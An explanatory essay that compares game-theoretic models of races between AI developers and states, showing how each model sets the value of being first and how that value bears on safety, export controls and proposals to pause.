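# Estimating First-Mover Advantage in AI Development Races

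## What a first-mover advantage is and what has to be estimated

In an AI development race, companies or states compete to be the first to build AI far more capable than today's. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Policymakers most often discuss the race between the United States and China, and companies within each country also race one another. The competitors hurry partly because they believe the first to succeed will gain something the second will not. Economists call this extra gain a first-mover advantage, and they studied it in ordinary markets for decades before anyone applied the idea to AI.

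### The difference between first and second

A first-mover advantage is the difference between what the first to develop a technology gains and what it would have gained by coming second. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American policy institute RAND, write A for the payoff to the country that develops AGI first and B for the payoff to the other, so the advantage is A − B. The two countries in their model are alike, so B is also what the winner would have got by coming second. Real countries differ, so an estimate meant to inform a country's decision has to compare that country's own payoffs from coming first and second. The advantage can also be negative, if a follower can copy the technology for much less than the leader spent developing it. The researchers mention that possibility but leave it out of their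 model.

Dividing the advantage by the winner's payoff gives the winner's advantage, W, on a scale from 0 to 1. W is 0 when second place is as good as first and 1 when the loser gets nothing. The scale doesn't cover cases where the loser's payoff is negative. This omission matters more for wars than for markets.

A first-mover advantage is different from the total value of the technology, though people often confuse the two. To describe the stakes, Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. That sum includes the value to everyone who uses AI, and most of it might exist no matter who came first.

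The size of the lead is also a separate question. Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), another RAND study, defines a first-mover advantage as an initial, time-limited lead in capability, deployment or infrastructure. A country six months ahead has a first-mover advantage by that definition, but may have almost none by the payoff definition. In an interview in Homeland Security Newswire's *Who’ll Win AI Race?*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman compares frontier AI to a car that keeps getting faster, where a top speed of 500 miles an hour matters to a racing driver but to almost nobody else. He expects the very best models to matter for cybersecurity and some cutting-edge research, while most users get by with models well short of the best.

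The advantage is also different from the probability of winning. A competitor with a one-in-ten chance of winning may gain as much from being first as the favourite would. To decide how hard to race, a competitor has to multiply the advantage by how much its effort would raise its probability of winning, because even a very large advantage is a poor reason for effort that barely changes the odds.

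### A valuable technology with almost no advantage

Suppose that two countries want a technology worth $1 trillion a year to any country that has it, and that we count their gains over 20 years. These figures are invented. The leader collects $20 trillion. How much the follower collects depends on how soon it gets the technology.

| Follower gets it after | First gains (A) | Second gains (B) | Advantage (A − B) | W | Both countries together |
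|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $20tn | $19.5tn | $0.5tn | 0.025 | $39.5tn |
| 10 years | $20tn | $10tn | $10tn | 0.5 | $30tn |
| Never | $20tn | $0 | $20tn | 1 | $20tn |

The two countries benefit most from the technology in the row where being first is worth least. Discounting future gains gives the early months slightly more weight. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, W in the top row rises from 0.025 to about 0.04.

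The example assumes that the leader benefits from its six-month lead only while it lasts. The leader does not use that time to win customers permanently, build a lasting technical edge or attack the follower. Much of the disagreement about first-mover advantage in AI is over whether six months would be long enough to do any of these things.

### Four quantities

For a real race, we have to estimate what the example assumed: how far ahead the leader is, how likely the lead is to last until the goal, whether the gap then grows or shrinks, and how much the gap is worth.

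Analysts state the lead in months or in capability. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones across dozens of tests. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, puts the American lead at "at least several months" and calls such estimates uncertain. How much capability a lead in months represents depends on how fast the field is moving. A six-month lead would be a much larger capability gap during an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating, than during ordinary progress.

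A developer that leads today may also lose its lead before it matters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that he expected Western laboratories to be well ahead by default, but he saw a clear path for China to compete by building more power and data centres and stealing the algorithms or the finished model. Followers also have legal methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, because they reuse efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven and train on the outputs of American models. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind with this help and would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. A follower can stay close this way for years, but it would lose much of this help if it took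 the lead.

Once someone reaches the goal, the gap between them and their rivals can change. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through publication, imitation, trade, theft or independent discovery, narrows it. Feedback can widen it, for instance if better AI helps its owner improve AI further. Small differences in the yearly rate add up over time. Sytsma calculates that a technology gap shrinking at 14 per cent a year halves in about five years.

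The value of the gap has to be estimated separately, because a better model does not by itself bring income or power. Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important front of the competition, but it says China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it more cheaply abroad.

### First to what?

These quantities mean little until the goal is defined, and writers on AI races define it differently. Abraham and colleagues define AGI as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance, and that breaks with existing AI and has materially different payoffs. The goal in OpenAI's charter, which Sytsma quotes, is systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Sytsma's own model sets a higher bar, AI that can perfectly replace human labour. Getting from "most" to "all" may take years, so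 a lead long enough for the easier goal might run out before anyone reaches the harder one.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI whose impact on the economy and on power is comparable to or larger than that of the industrial revolution. This term is also used inconsistently. Anthropic, which expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, associates the term with a level of intelligence, a "country of geniuses in a data center". A system could reach that level some time before its economic effects appeared, so a race to build the system and a race to benefit from it might have different winners.

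*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes superintelligence, a later stage of AI development, as AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, or even humanity's combined intelligence. Superintelligence is usually discussed together with decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a superiority large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. This is the extreme case of a first-mover advantage, in which the winner decides what the loser gets. A very large advantage can still fall far short of it. Sytsma's decisive economic advantage, for example, is a state of competition in which economic feedback widens an early lead until the follower cannot restore the balance, whether or not the leader tries to dominate anyone.

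### Months that decide everything, or leads that wear away

Aschenbrenner makes a strong claim about the advantage of being first. In *Situational Awareness*, he expects superintelligence to mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's 20- to 30-year edge in military technology in the Gulf War, when it destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. Given a rapid intelligence explosion, he writes, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. This claim depends heavily on the explosion being rapid, and he calls the result plausible, not certain. He reaches it by argument and historical analogy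 and attaches no probability to it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more guarded version of the claim in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He saw "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead could become a durable one, since AI systems can eventually help to make smarter AI systems.

The opposing view compares AGI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which are used across the whole economy. As Sytsma describes it, AGI could transform the world and still spread to rivals. They invest, imitate and shift resources towards whatever works, so early leads tend to erode, and the main uncertainty is how long that takes. The recent record of AI gives this view some support. By Amodei's own estimate, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close in late 2024 to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, at lower cost.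 But that happened before AI did much of the work of AI research, and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on that change. People on either side can accept the same estimate of today's lead. They disagree about how the gap will change afterwards, and Sytsma complains that both camps have argued mostly from intuition.

### Companies and states race for different prizes

A company that comes first can hope for customers and revenue to help train its next model. Furman observes that the leading laboratories' valuations and capital spending are what one would expect of firms aiming for a "winner-take-most" market, as Google won in search and Meta in social networking. Amadori and colleagues quote an investor pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later cycles. The deck is a sales document, so it is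 better evidence of what Anthropic wanted investors to believe than of how markets behave.

States want some of the same things as companies, such as access to new markets and influence over technical standards. Abraham and colleagues add geopolitical leverage and military advantage to states' goals. A company that comes second may never recover its investment, but its country can lose very little if the winner is domestic or willing to sell, because its citizens and armed forces can then use the winner's product.

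A race between countries can have a clear winner even when the race between their companies has none. Amodei's essay on export controls describes a "unipolar" world in which only the United States and its allies have powerful AI, and in that world several American companies have it at once. The first-mover advantage would be large for the country and perhaps negligible for any one company. An estimate for one race therefore does not apply to the other, although the races overlap. Abraham and colleagues link the two by assuming that countries steer what their companies do. How far the US or Chinese government could do so is an open question.

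### Where the number enters decisions

An estimate of the first-mover advantage is most directly useful for deciding how much effort to spend on safety. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a country that hurries makes a riskier AGI more likely, and both countries suffer the harm if things go wrong. A country gains by hurrying alone if the increase in its chance of winning, multiplied by the advantage, exceeds that harm. If hurrying raises the chance from 50 to 70 per cent, the advantage has to be more than five times the shared harm. If the advantage is smaller than that, mutual restraint becomes stable, as long as each country trusts the other to keep to it.

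The size of the lead also affects the choice between speed and caution, but in the opposite direction. Amodei, in an interview with ChinaTalk, suggested that a country two years ahead might use six months of that lead to make its systems safe. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. A larger lead therefore leaves more room to be careful, even though a larger advantage from being first is a reason to hurry, and an analyst who treats the two as one number can get the advice backwards.

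Export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, rest on similar estimates. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, argues that tighter controls, along with measures to stop those laboratories copying American models, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If gaps shrink over time, the controls only delay China catching up, and the benefits of that delay have to outweigh the harms of the controls. If gaps widen by themselves, the same delay could settle the outcome permanently. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls of October 2022 partly to the fear that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages", but it is hard to weigh the benefits of controls against their harms without specifying those advantages.

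The debate about slowing AI development usually treats a country's lead as the limit on how much it can slow down. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the United States only six to nine months ahead of China and concluded that "every month counts". Amodei favours a slower pace but accepts that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead before China passes them. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The ChinaTalk article on a slowdown questions whether the lead is the limit, since a follower that relies on the leader's progress slows down when the leader does.

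Whether a formal agreement between rivals holds depends on how much a lead is worth. Aschenbrenner contrasts AI with the arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme could not have overturned the balance. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a secret programme could overturn the balance, and each side would have reason to break the agreement before the other did. If leads wear away, a side that cheats gains much less, and inspectors have more time to catch it.

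## How race models set the value of being first

Researchers who model AI races mostly use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each competitor chooses the level of caution that serves it best given what its rivals do. To work out that choice, the modeller has to specify what a competitor receives if it wins, if it loses and if the technology causes a disaster. Every race model therefore contains a number or symbol for the first-mover advantage. Five models that appeared between 2013 and 2026 set its value very differently.

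### What the loser receives

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 causes a disaster one time in five. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 therefore values a rival's success as much as its own, while one with e = 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

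The result depends heavily on e, the enmity between the teams. Suppose two teams have capabilities that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. At e = 1, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium, where neither team gains by changing its choice, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. At e = 0.5, both teams choose full safety and the risk is zero. If the teams know each other's capabilities, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 67 to 42 per cent. The paper's charts use these two values as illustrations, and the researchers offer no evidence for either.

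An analyst would want to separate what a country materially loses by coming second from how much it dislikes seeing its rival win, but enmity combines the two. A country might get cheap access to the winner's AI and still hate to see its rival win. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, and trust may change how a country feels about losing without changing what it materially loses. An analyst cannot estimate that feeling from market data. Because e compares a rival's success with a disaster, a team that comes to fear disasters more will also have a lower e, even if it expects to lose just as much by coming second.

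Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a separate symbol for the cost of a disaster. In their model, two states either race towards superintelligence or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if the winner loses control of its system. W is the winner's advantage, and C is the cost of a disaster relative to the value of winning. C can be larger than 1, because losing civilisation may be much worse than winning the race is good. On this scale, enmity (e) equals W/(1 + C). An enmity of 0.5 could therefore describe either a winner-takes-all race in which a disaster is as bad as victory is good (W = 1, C = 1), or a race with half that advantage in which a disaster only destroys the prize (W = 0.5, C = 0).

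In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, W equals 1 − B/A. The winner's payoff, A, covers the expected benefits of developing and using AGI, while the loser's payoff, B, covers only its gains from adopting the winner's AGI. Because the researchers don't assign a number to either payoff, they can work out how large the advantage would have to be to drive a race, but not whether it is that large.

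In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) divides the value of a safe AGI between a leader, who gets the share 1 − S, and a follower, who gets S, and sets S at an extreme value, approximately zero. Tan argues that AGI would speed up its owner's progress in every field from automated research to weapons, citing Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* but no data. Because S is a share of a fixed total, it has to be converted before it can be compared with the other parameters. For example, a follower with a quarter of the total gets a third of what the leader gets, so W is about 0.67. The fixed total also rules out a case that matters for AI, in which the follower gains nearly the full value of the technology a few months late and the leader loses nothing.

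### Income before the finish

All these payoffs arrive at the end of the race. AI companies and their countries also earn money along the way, which changes how much finishing first is worth to them. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into rounds. Competitors share a market benefit in every round, and whoever completes the last round first takes a final prize. A developer that follows safety procedures pays a small cost and moves at normal speed. One that ignores them moves faster but risks a setback that wipes out its gains.

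Han and colleagues set the final prize at 10,000, the market benefit at 4 per round, the cost of safety at 1 and the reckless developer's speed at 1.5 times normal. The loser gets none of the final prize, so W is 1 for that part of the payoff. The same prize can produce a desperate race or ordinary commercial competition, depending on the length of the race. Over 100 rounds, the market benefit totals 400, and the final prize is worth 25 times as much. Over a million rounds, the market benefit totals 4 million, and the prize adds only 0.25 per cent.

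In a simulated population of 100 competitors who tend to copy whoever is doing best, with a 60 per cent risk of a setback, reckless developers took over in short races and careful ones in long races. In short races, recklessness spreads whenever the risk is below 78 per cent, although above 33 per cent the competitors would be better off on average if all were careful. The size of the prize affects neither threshold, because a reckless developer that suffers a setback loses exactly what it would have won, so a larger prize raises the gain and the loss in proportion. This would not hold if a disaster destroyed more than the prize.

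Abraham and colleagues also model a race in which AGI has some chance of arriving in each round, and both countries earn returns on ordinary progress until it does. Restraint can then hold even when the final advantage is large, if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development earns more in the meantime. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and a country that hurries throughout expects to gain 9 units from this when AGI arrives, after subtracting the shared harm. Mutual caution outweighs that gain if it brings slightly more than 1 unit of extra income per round. But this condition may be hard to meet, because a country that hurries alone would normally expect to reach the market sooner and earn more.

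### The five models on one scale

The table below sets the winner's payoff to 1 in every model. The conversions leave out the cost of development.

| Model | What the loser gets | W on the common scale | Values of W used | Cost of disaster | Basis for W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1 − e | e(1 + C) | Depends on C; e is 1 or 0.5 | Included in e | Assumed |
| Han and colleagues | None of the final prize, some market income | 1 for the final prize | 1 | The reckless developer loses its gains (C = 0) | Assumed |
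| Abraham and colleagues | B, against A for the winner | 1 − B/A | None | Shared cost, no value given | Left open |
| Tan | S, against 1 − S for the winner | (1 − 2S)/(1 − S) | About 1 | Shared cost, no value given | Assumed |
| Roussel and colleagues | 1 − W | W | 1 and 0.7 | C, varied | Assumed |

Nobody measured these values of W or asked experts to estimate them. The figure with the most evidence behind it is the 15 per cent risk of disaster that Roussel and colleagues assign to a state that races. They chose it after looking at surveys, including data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. These surveys support a substantial risk, but not 15 per cent specifically, and they don't measure the advantage of winning.

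Several papers set W to 1, but this is not independent confirmation that the true value is high. Tan builds on Armstrong and colleagues and on Bostrom's book, as do Roussel and colleagues. Modellers also have good reason to start from the winner-takes-all case, because it shows the effects of competition most clearly.

In four of the models, the loser's worst possible payoff is zero. Tan writes that the follower would lose its sovereignty, but setting S to zero means only that it gains nothing from AGI. A government that expected to be conquered would value second place well below zero, which would make W larger than 1. Only Armstrong and colleagues allow for this, because their loser can be as badly off as the victim of a disaster.

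### How large an advantage would justify rushing

A common scale lets us ask how large W must be before a competitor gains by cutting corners. This example uses invented figures and is not from any of the five papers. Two evenly matched competitors each win with probability ½ if both are cautious. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 1 − W, and both get −C in a disaster. If only one is cautious, the one that rushes wins with a higher probability, p, but if it wins, its system causes a disaster with probability d.

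If both are cautious, each expects 1 − W/2. The competitor that rushes expects 1 − (1 − p)W − pd(1 + C). The last term is the probability that it wins and causes a disaster, multiplied by what it then loses, which is the prize of 1 plus the damage C. Rushing is better if

W > pd(1 + C)/(p − ½).

Suppose that rushing raises the chance of winning to 70 per cent and carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. If a disaster is as bad as victory is good (C = 1), the threshold is 0.7, so the competitor should rush only if second place is worth less than 30 per cent of first place. If a disaster destroys the prize but does no other harm (C = 0), the threshold falls to 0.35. Once C exceeds about 1.86, the threshold is above 1 and no advantage on this scale justifies rushing.

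The other inputs matter as much as the cost of a disaster. With C at 1, halving the risk to 5 per cent also halves the threshold, to 0.35. If rushing raises the chance of winning only to 60 per cent, the threshold is 1.2 and rushing is never worthwhile, while at 90 per cent the threshold is 0.45. Each model therefore needs a contest function, a formula that turns the rivals' efforts or capabilities into each one's probability of winning. An error in this function can change the answer as much as an error in W.

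### Does a shared disaster cancel out?

The example assumes a cautious rival. Tan argues that once a race is under way, even an enormous shared disaster would not deter anyone. The argument compares leading with following at the moment when an AGI is ready to deploy. The leader pays the development cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and the leader gets its share of the value V, and otherwise it suffers the disaster D. The follower avoids the development cost and gets a smaller share, but it suffers the same disaster with the same probability. A competitor prefers to lead if

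(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I > SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from the disaster stands on both sides, so it drops out and leaves (1 − 2S)πV > I.

As an invented example, if the development cost is 1, the probability of safety is 80 per cent and the follower's share is zero, competitors deploy as soon as AGI is worth more than 1.25, whether a disaster would cause a loss of 50 or 500. A developer without rivals would wait until AGI was worth 13.75 if the loss were 50, and 126.25 if it were 500. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", in which competitors deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse disaster widens the region because it raises only the lone developer's threshold. The probability of disaster still affects competitors, since a leader whose AGI fails also loses the prize. If the probability of safety falls to 40 per cent, they wait until AGI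 is worth 2.5.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that if one competitor waits, its rival will deploy. Tan's own comparison with nuclear deterrence shows why this assumption matters. In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds back a first strike preserves the peace, so the cost of war still discourages attack. The payoffs in Abraham and colleagues' model include both situations. If its rival accelerates, a country suffers the shared cost whatever it does, and its best reply is always to accelerate. If its rival is cautious, the country can avoid that cost by holding back. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas a rival's acceleration is now the default. The algebra cannot establish that default, which is a claim about how governments and companies will behave.

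The disaster must also be equally likely whichever developer deploys. When Tan drops this assumption, the comparison again includes D, multiplied by the difference between a developer's own probability of safety and its rival's. A worse disaster then gives a developer more reason to hurry if it believes it is the safer of the two. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. But if a developer knows that its haste makes it the less safe of the two, a larger D is a reason to let its rival go first.

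Timing can also break the cancellation. Safety improves with research time in Tan's model, but Tan compares the leader and the rival deploying at the same moment. A leader who is six months ahead is choosing between deploying today and letting the rival deploy in six months. Suppose that the risk of disaster falls from 37 per cent after two years of safety research to 29 per cent after two and a half, which fits Tan's formula if safety research progresses at a rate of 0.5 a year. If a disaster is ten times as bad as the prize is good, the lower risk is worth about 0.8 of the prize. The leader gives up an expected 0.63 of the prize by letting its rival win, so it does better to wait even if it then comes second. Tan accepts the related point that the risk of disaster could again affect a leader's decision if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was far from ready.

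Tan lists equal losses for the two rivals as a simplification, but the losses would cancel without it. Each country compares leading with following, so its own loss cancels if it is the same in both cases, however much its rival would lose. In the main model of Han and colleagues, only the reckless developer suffers the setback, so nothing cancels. They also tried versions in which the reckless developer's rival shares the loss. Short races hardly changed, because a developer that has already lost the prize has little left to lose. In long races, recklessness became more common, as we would expect from Tan's argument.

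Tan's remedies work by changing these payoffs. A leader could post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, which would penalize only the leader. To match the full social cost, the deposit would have to be twice each side's loss from the disaster, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize, for instance under a windfall clause, a treaty that requires it to pass on part of its gains. In the numerical example above, with a disaster loss of 50, the follower would need about 48 per cent of the total, which brings W down to 0.09. But a winner powerful enough to justify setting S at zero could probably refuse to pay, so a promise to share would be hard to believe under the same assumption that makes sharing necessary.

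### When restraint is self-interested

Roussel and colleagues reply that if C is large enough, pausing is in a state's own interest, and in their model this can hold even when its rival races. The risk in the model depends on who wins. A state that paused faces no risk if it wins, while a state that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. Pausing raises the chance that the safer side wins, so C still affects the state's choice.

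For an invented example with p at 70 per cent and d at 10 per cent, the table gives the W above which rushing is worthwhile. If the rival rushes and the risk depends on who wins, the condition for rushing to be worthwhile becomes W > (1 − p)d(1 + C)/((1 − d)(p − ½)). In the last column, one competitor's rushing is enough to create the risk, whoever wins. A value of 1 or more means that rushing is never worthwhile on this scale.

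| Cost of disaster (C) | Rival is cautious | Rival rushes, risk depends on the winner | Rival rushes, risk is the same whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.10 | 1.00 | 0 |

The cancellation appears in the last column, where any advantage justifies rushing. In the column before it, a rival's haste roughly halves the threshold, but the threshold still depends on the harm a disaster would do. With C at 1 and W at 0.5, a competitor does best to copy its rival, so two cautious competitors would stay cautious if they trusted each other.

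Roussel and colleagues use the same logic to describe four "worlds". For evenly matched states, with W at 1 and little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give boundaries at a C of about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race (Preemption). Between the two values, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race (Trust). Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). Lowering W to 0.7 moves the boundaries down to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about the technology also lowers them, because racing then increases the chance of winning by less.

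The remaining world, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead of the other. Suppose that the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both behaved alike, that W is 1 and that C is 2. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and has more to lose from an accident than the follower. The follower races because doing so against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Two evenly matched states with the same W and C could have agreed to pause, so in this case a large lead makes mutual restraint harder.

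The case for pausing alone depends on how Roussel and colleagues define a pause. In their model, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence. It wins about 18 per cent of the time against an equal rival that races, and its system then carries no risk. This describes slow, careful development better than the moratorium in the paper's argument. A state that stopped development entirely could not win, and if we set its chance of winning to zero, C cancels against a racing rival, as it does for Tan. A joint halt would still remove the danger, but the model overstates its appeal because it assumes someone still gets a safe superintelligence when both states pause. The model also ends the race at the first success, though the researchers acknowledge that a loser might carry on and build an unsafe system.

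Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see C as large enough, citing open letters by AI researchers, a 2023 poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year, and the founding of national AI safety institutes. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Most of the evidence they cite concerns how likely people think a disaster is, or whether they want something done about it, whereas C measures how bad a disaster would be compared with winning. The model holds the probability of disaster fixed, but leaders can disagree about it as well as about C. In the invented example, a leader who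 thought a disaster would be 20 times as bad as victory would be good, but put the risk at only 1 per cent, would still rush against a cautious rival if W were above about 0.74.

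## How a lead becomes a chance of winning

The worked example above assumed that rushing raises a competitor's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent. A full model has to derive those figures from a contest function, which economists usually base on either a gap in capability or a head start in time.

### From a capability gap to a probability

Roussel and colleagues use the logistic function, an S-shaped curve:

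P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

P is the leader's probability of winning if both states behave alike, Δ is the capability gap, and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With no gap, P is 50 per cent. With a gap of 0.1, the leader wins 73 per cent of the time if σ is 0.1 and 62 per cent if σ is 0.2. The researchers use these two values of σ in their charts but give no data to support either. As σ approaches zero, the slightest gap guarantees victory, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the highest score always wins.

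Only the ratio of Δ to σ affects the result, so doubling both changes nothing. Capability has no natural unit. Roussel and colleagues describe the gap as a combination of computing power, research progress and GDP, but they give no formula for combining them. The only fixed comparison in the model is that racing instead of pausing adds 0.15 to capability. A leader that is 0.1 ahead and pauses is therefore effectively 0.05 behind a follower that races. Its chance of winning falls from 73 to 38 per cent if σ is 0.1, and about half as much, from 62 to 44 per cent, if σ is 0.2 and the outcome is less predictable.

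The logistic function depends on the difference between competitors' efforts, while another common form, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, depends on their ratio. In the simplest version of Tullock's form, a competitor's chance of winning is its own effort divided by everyone's combined effort. A developer with 10 units of computing power against a rival's 8 then wins 56 per cent of the time. If both add 90 units, its chance drops to 50.5 per cent, whereas a logistic function of the same units would leave it unchanged. The choice of form therefore determines whether a fixed lead in chips is estimated to keep its value while both sides build data centres.

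In some models, the size of the lead doesn't matter. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary and unreviewed paper, assumes that the first firm to release an AI system takes a fixed share of the market, so a lead of one day is as good as a lead of one year. Both firms release earlier when that share is larger. The assumption suits a prize that depends only on order, such as a patent, better than a market in which customers can switch to a later product.

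### From a head start to a probability

Economists developed the second approach to study patent races, where the first inventor takes the prize and nobody knows when the breakthrough will come. In the early models, by Glenn Loury (1979) and by Lee and Wilde (1980), each firm chooses once how much to invest, and investing more raises the rate at which it may reach a breakthrough. A firm's chance of winning is its rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates, which is Tullock's formula again. In these models, a firm that has worked for ten years without success is no closer to the breakthrough than one that started yesterday, so a firm can be ahead only by having a higher rate.

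In later models, a firm's progress affects its chance of winning. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, credit Reinganum (1982) with letting firms commit to investment that changes over time, and Harris and Vickers (1985 and 1987), among others, with studying firms that watch and respond to each other's progress. In such races, a firm that falls behind may become discouraged. If the leader needs one more breakthrough, the follower needs two, and both work equally fast, the follower wins only by making the next two breakthroughs, so the leader wins 75 per cent of the time. If the follower becomes discouraged and works at half the leader's speed, the leader's chance rises to 89 per cent. A lead can therefore reinforce itself through its effect on effort, even if the technology does nothing to speed up research.

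A head start in months is simpler to work with. Suppose that the follower cannot succeed during the next L months, and that from then on both developers have the same arrival rate, r. The leader succeeds during those months with probability 1 − e^(−rL). If it doesn't, the two are level and each has an even chance. The leader's overall chance is

P = 1 − ½e^(−rL).

The average time the leader still needs is 1/r, so the same lead is worth more when the goal is close.

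| Average time the leader still needs | 4-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 53% | 59% |
| 24 months | 58% | 70% |
| 6 months | 74% | 93% |

The same measured lead can therefore imply different chances of winning. Two analysts who agree that a country is four months ahead can put its chance at 58 and 74 per cent because they disagree about how far away AGI is. The formula also assumes that the follower works as fast as the leader once it starts. If the leader needs 24 months on average and the follower, after its four-month delay, needs only 12, the leader wins 44 per cent of the time.

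Constant arrival rates also make the dates very hard to predict, which favours the follower. If instead each developer's arrival date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months, and the leader's expected date is four months earlier, the leader wins 68 per cent of the time, however distant the goal is. If half of the variance comes from a factor they share, such as how hard AGI turns out to be, the leader's chance rises to 75 per cent. Forecasters can disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive and still agree on who will probably get there first, because a delay that affects both developers equally does not change their order.

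### A contest inferred from an assumed speed

These examples do not show how much a lead matters among real AI companies. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to infer this from how fast they might race. In the model, three laboratories go through a takeoff period, which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research, spends 5 per cent on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up.

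A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys them all. If none occurs, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and each laboratory's chance of winning is a logistic function of the arrival dates. Every laboratory also keeps a business worth a third of the prize, whether or not it wins, so W for a company is 0.75.

Gan uses the term "sensitivity" for how strongly arriving early is linked to winning the contest, and fits a value of 0.075 per month. Each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against any one rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. Against a single rival, a laboratory with a four-month lead wins 57 per cent of the time, close to the 58 per cent in the head-start example with 24 months to go. But Gan's figure is the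 chance of winning the commercial prize, which the first laboratory to arrive can still lose.

To fit this value, Gan first assumes that racing laboratories put 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research. That takes them through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. If all three laboratories took slightly longer, they would reduce their cumulative hazard, the sum of the risks over time, at a rate of 8.3 per cent per month of delay. Gan calls this rate the value of a month. A month's delay would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent.

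A laboratory that slows down alone gets only a third of this benefit, about 2.75 per cent, because its own research creates only a third of the hazard. It will keep racing only if arriving a month earlier is worth at least that much. A 3 per cent yearly discount rate accounts for 0.25 per cent, and Gan attributes the remaining 2.5 per cent to better odds of winning the prize. When these figures are multiplied by three to match the value of a month, discounting and the shared hazard account for 0.75 of the 8.3 per cent, and the contest has to account for the other 7.5.

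If a common rule sets one research share for all three laboratories, they arrive together and one of them still gets the prize. A month's delay therefore loses them only the 0.25 per cent, so they keep slowing down until a further month would reduce the hazard by no more than that.

| Case in Gan's model | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
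| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest sensitivity doubled | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
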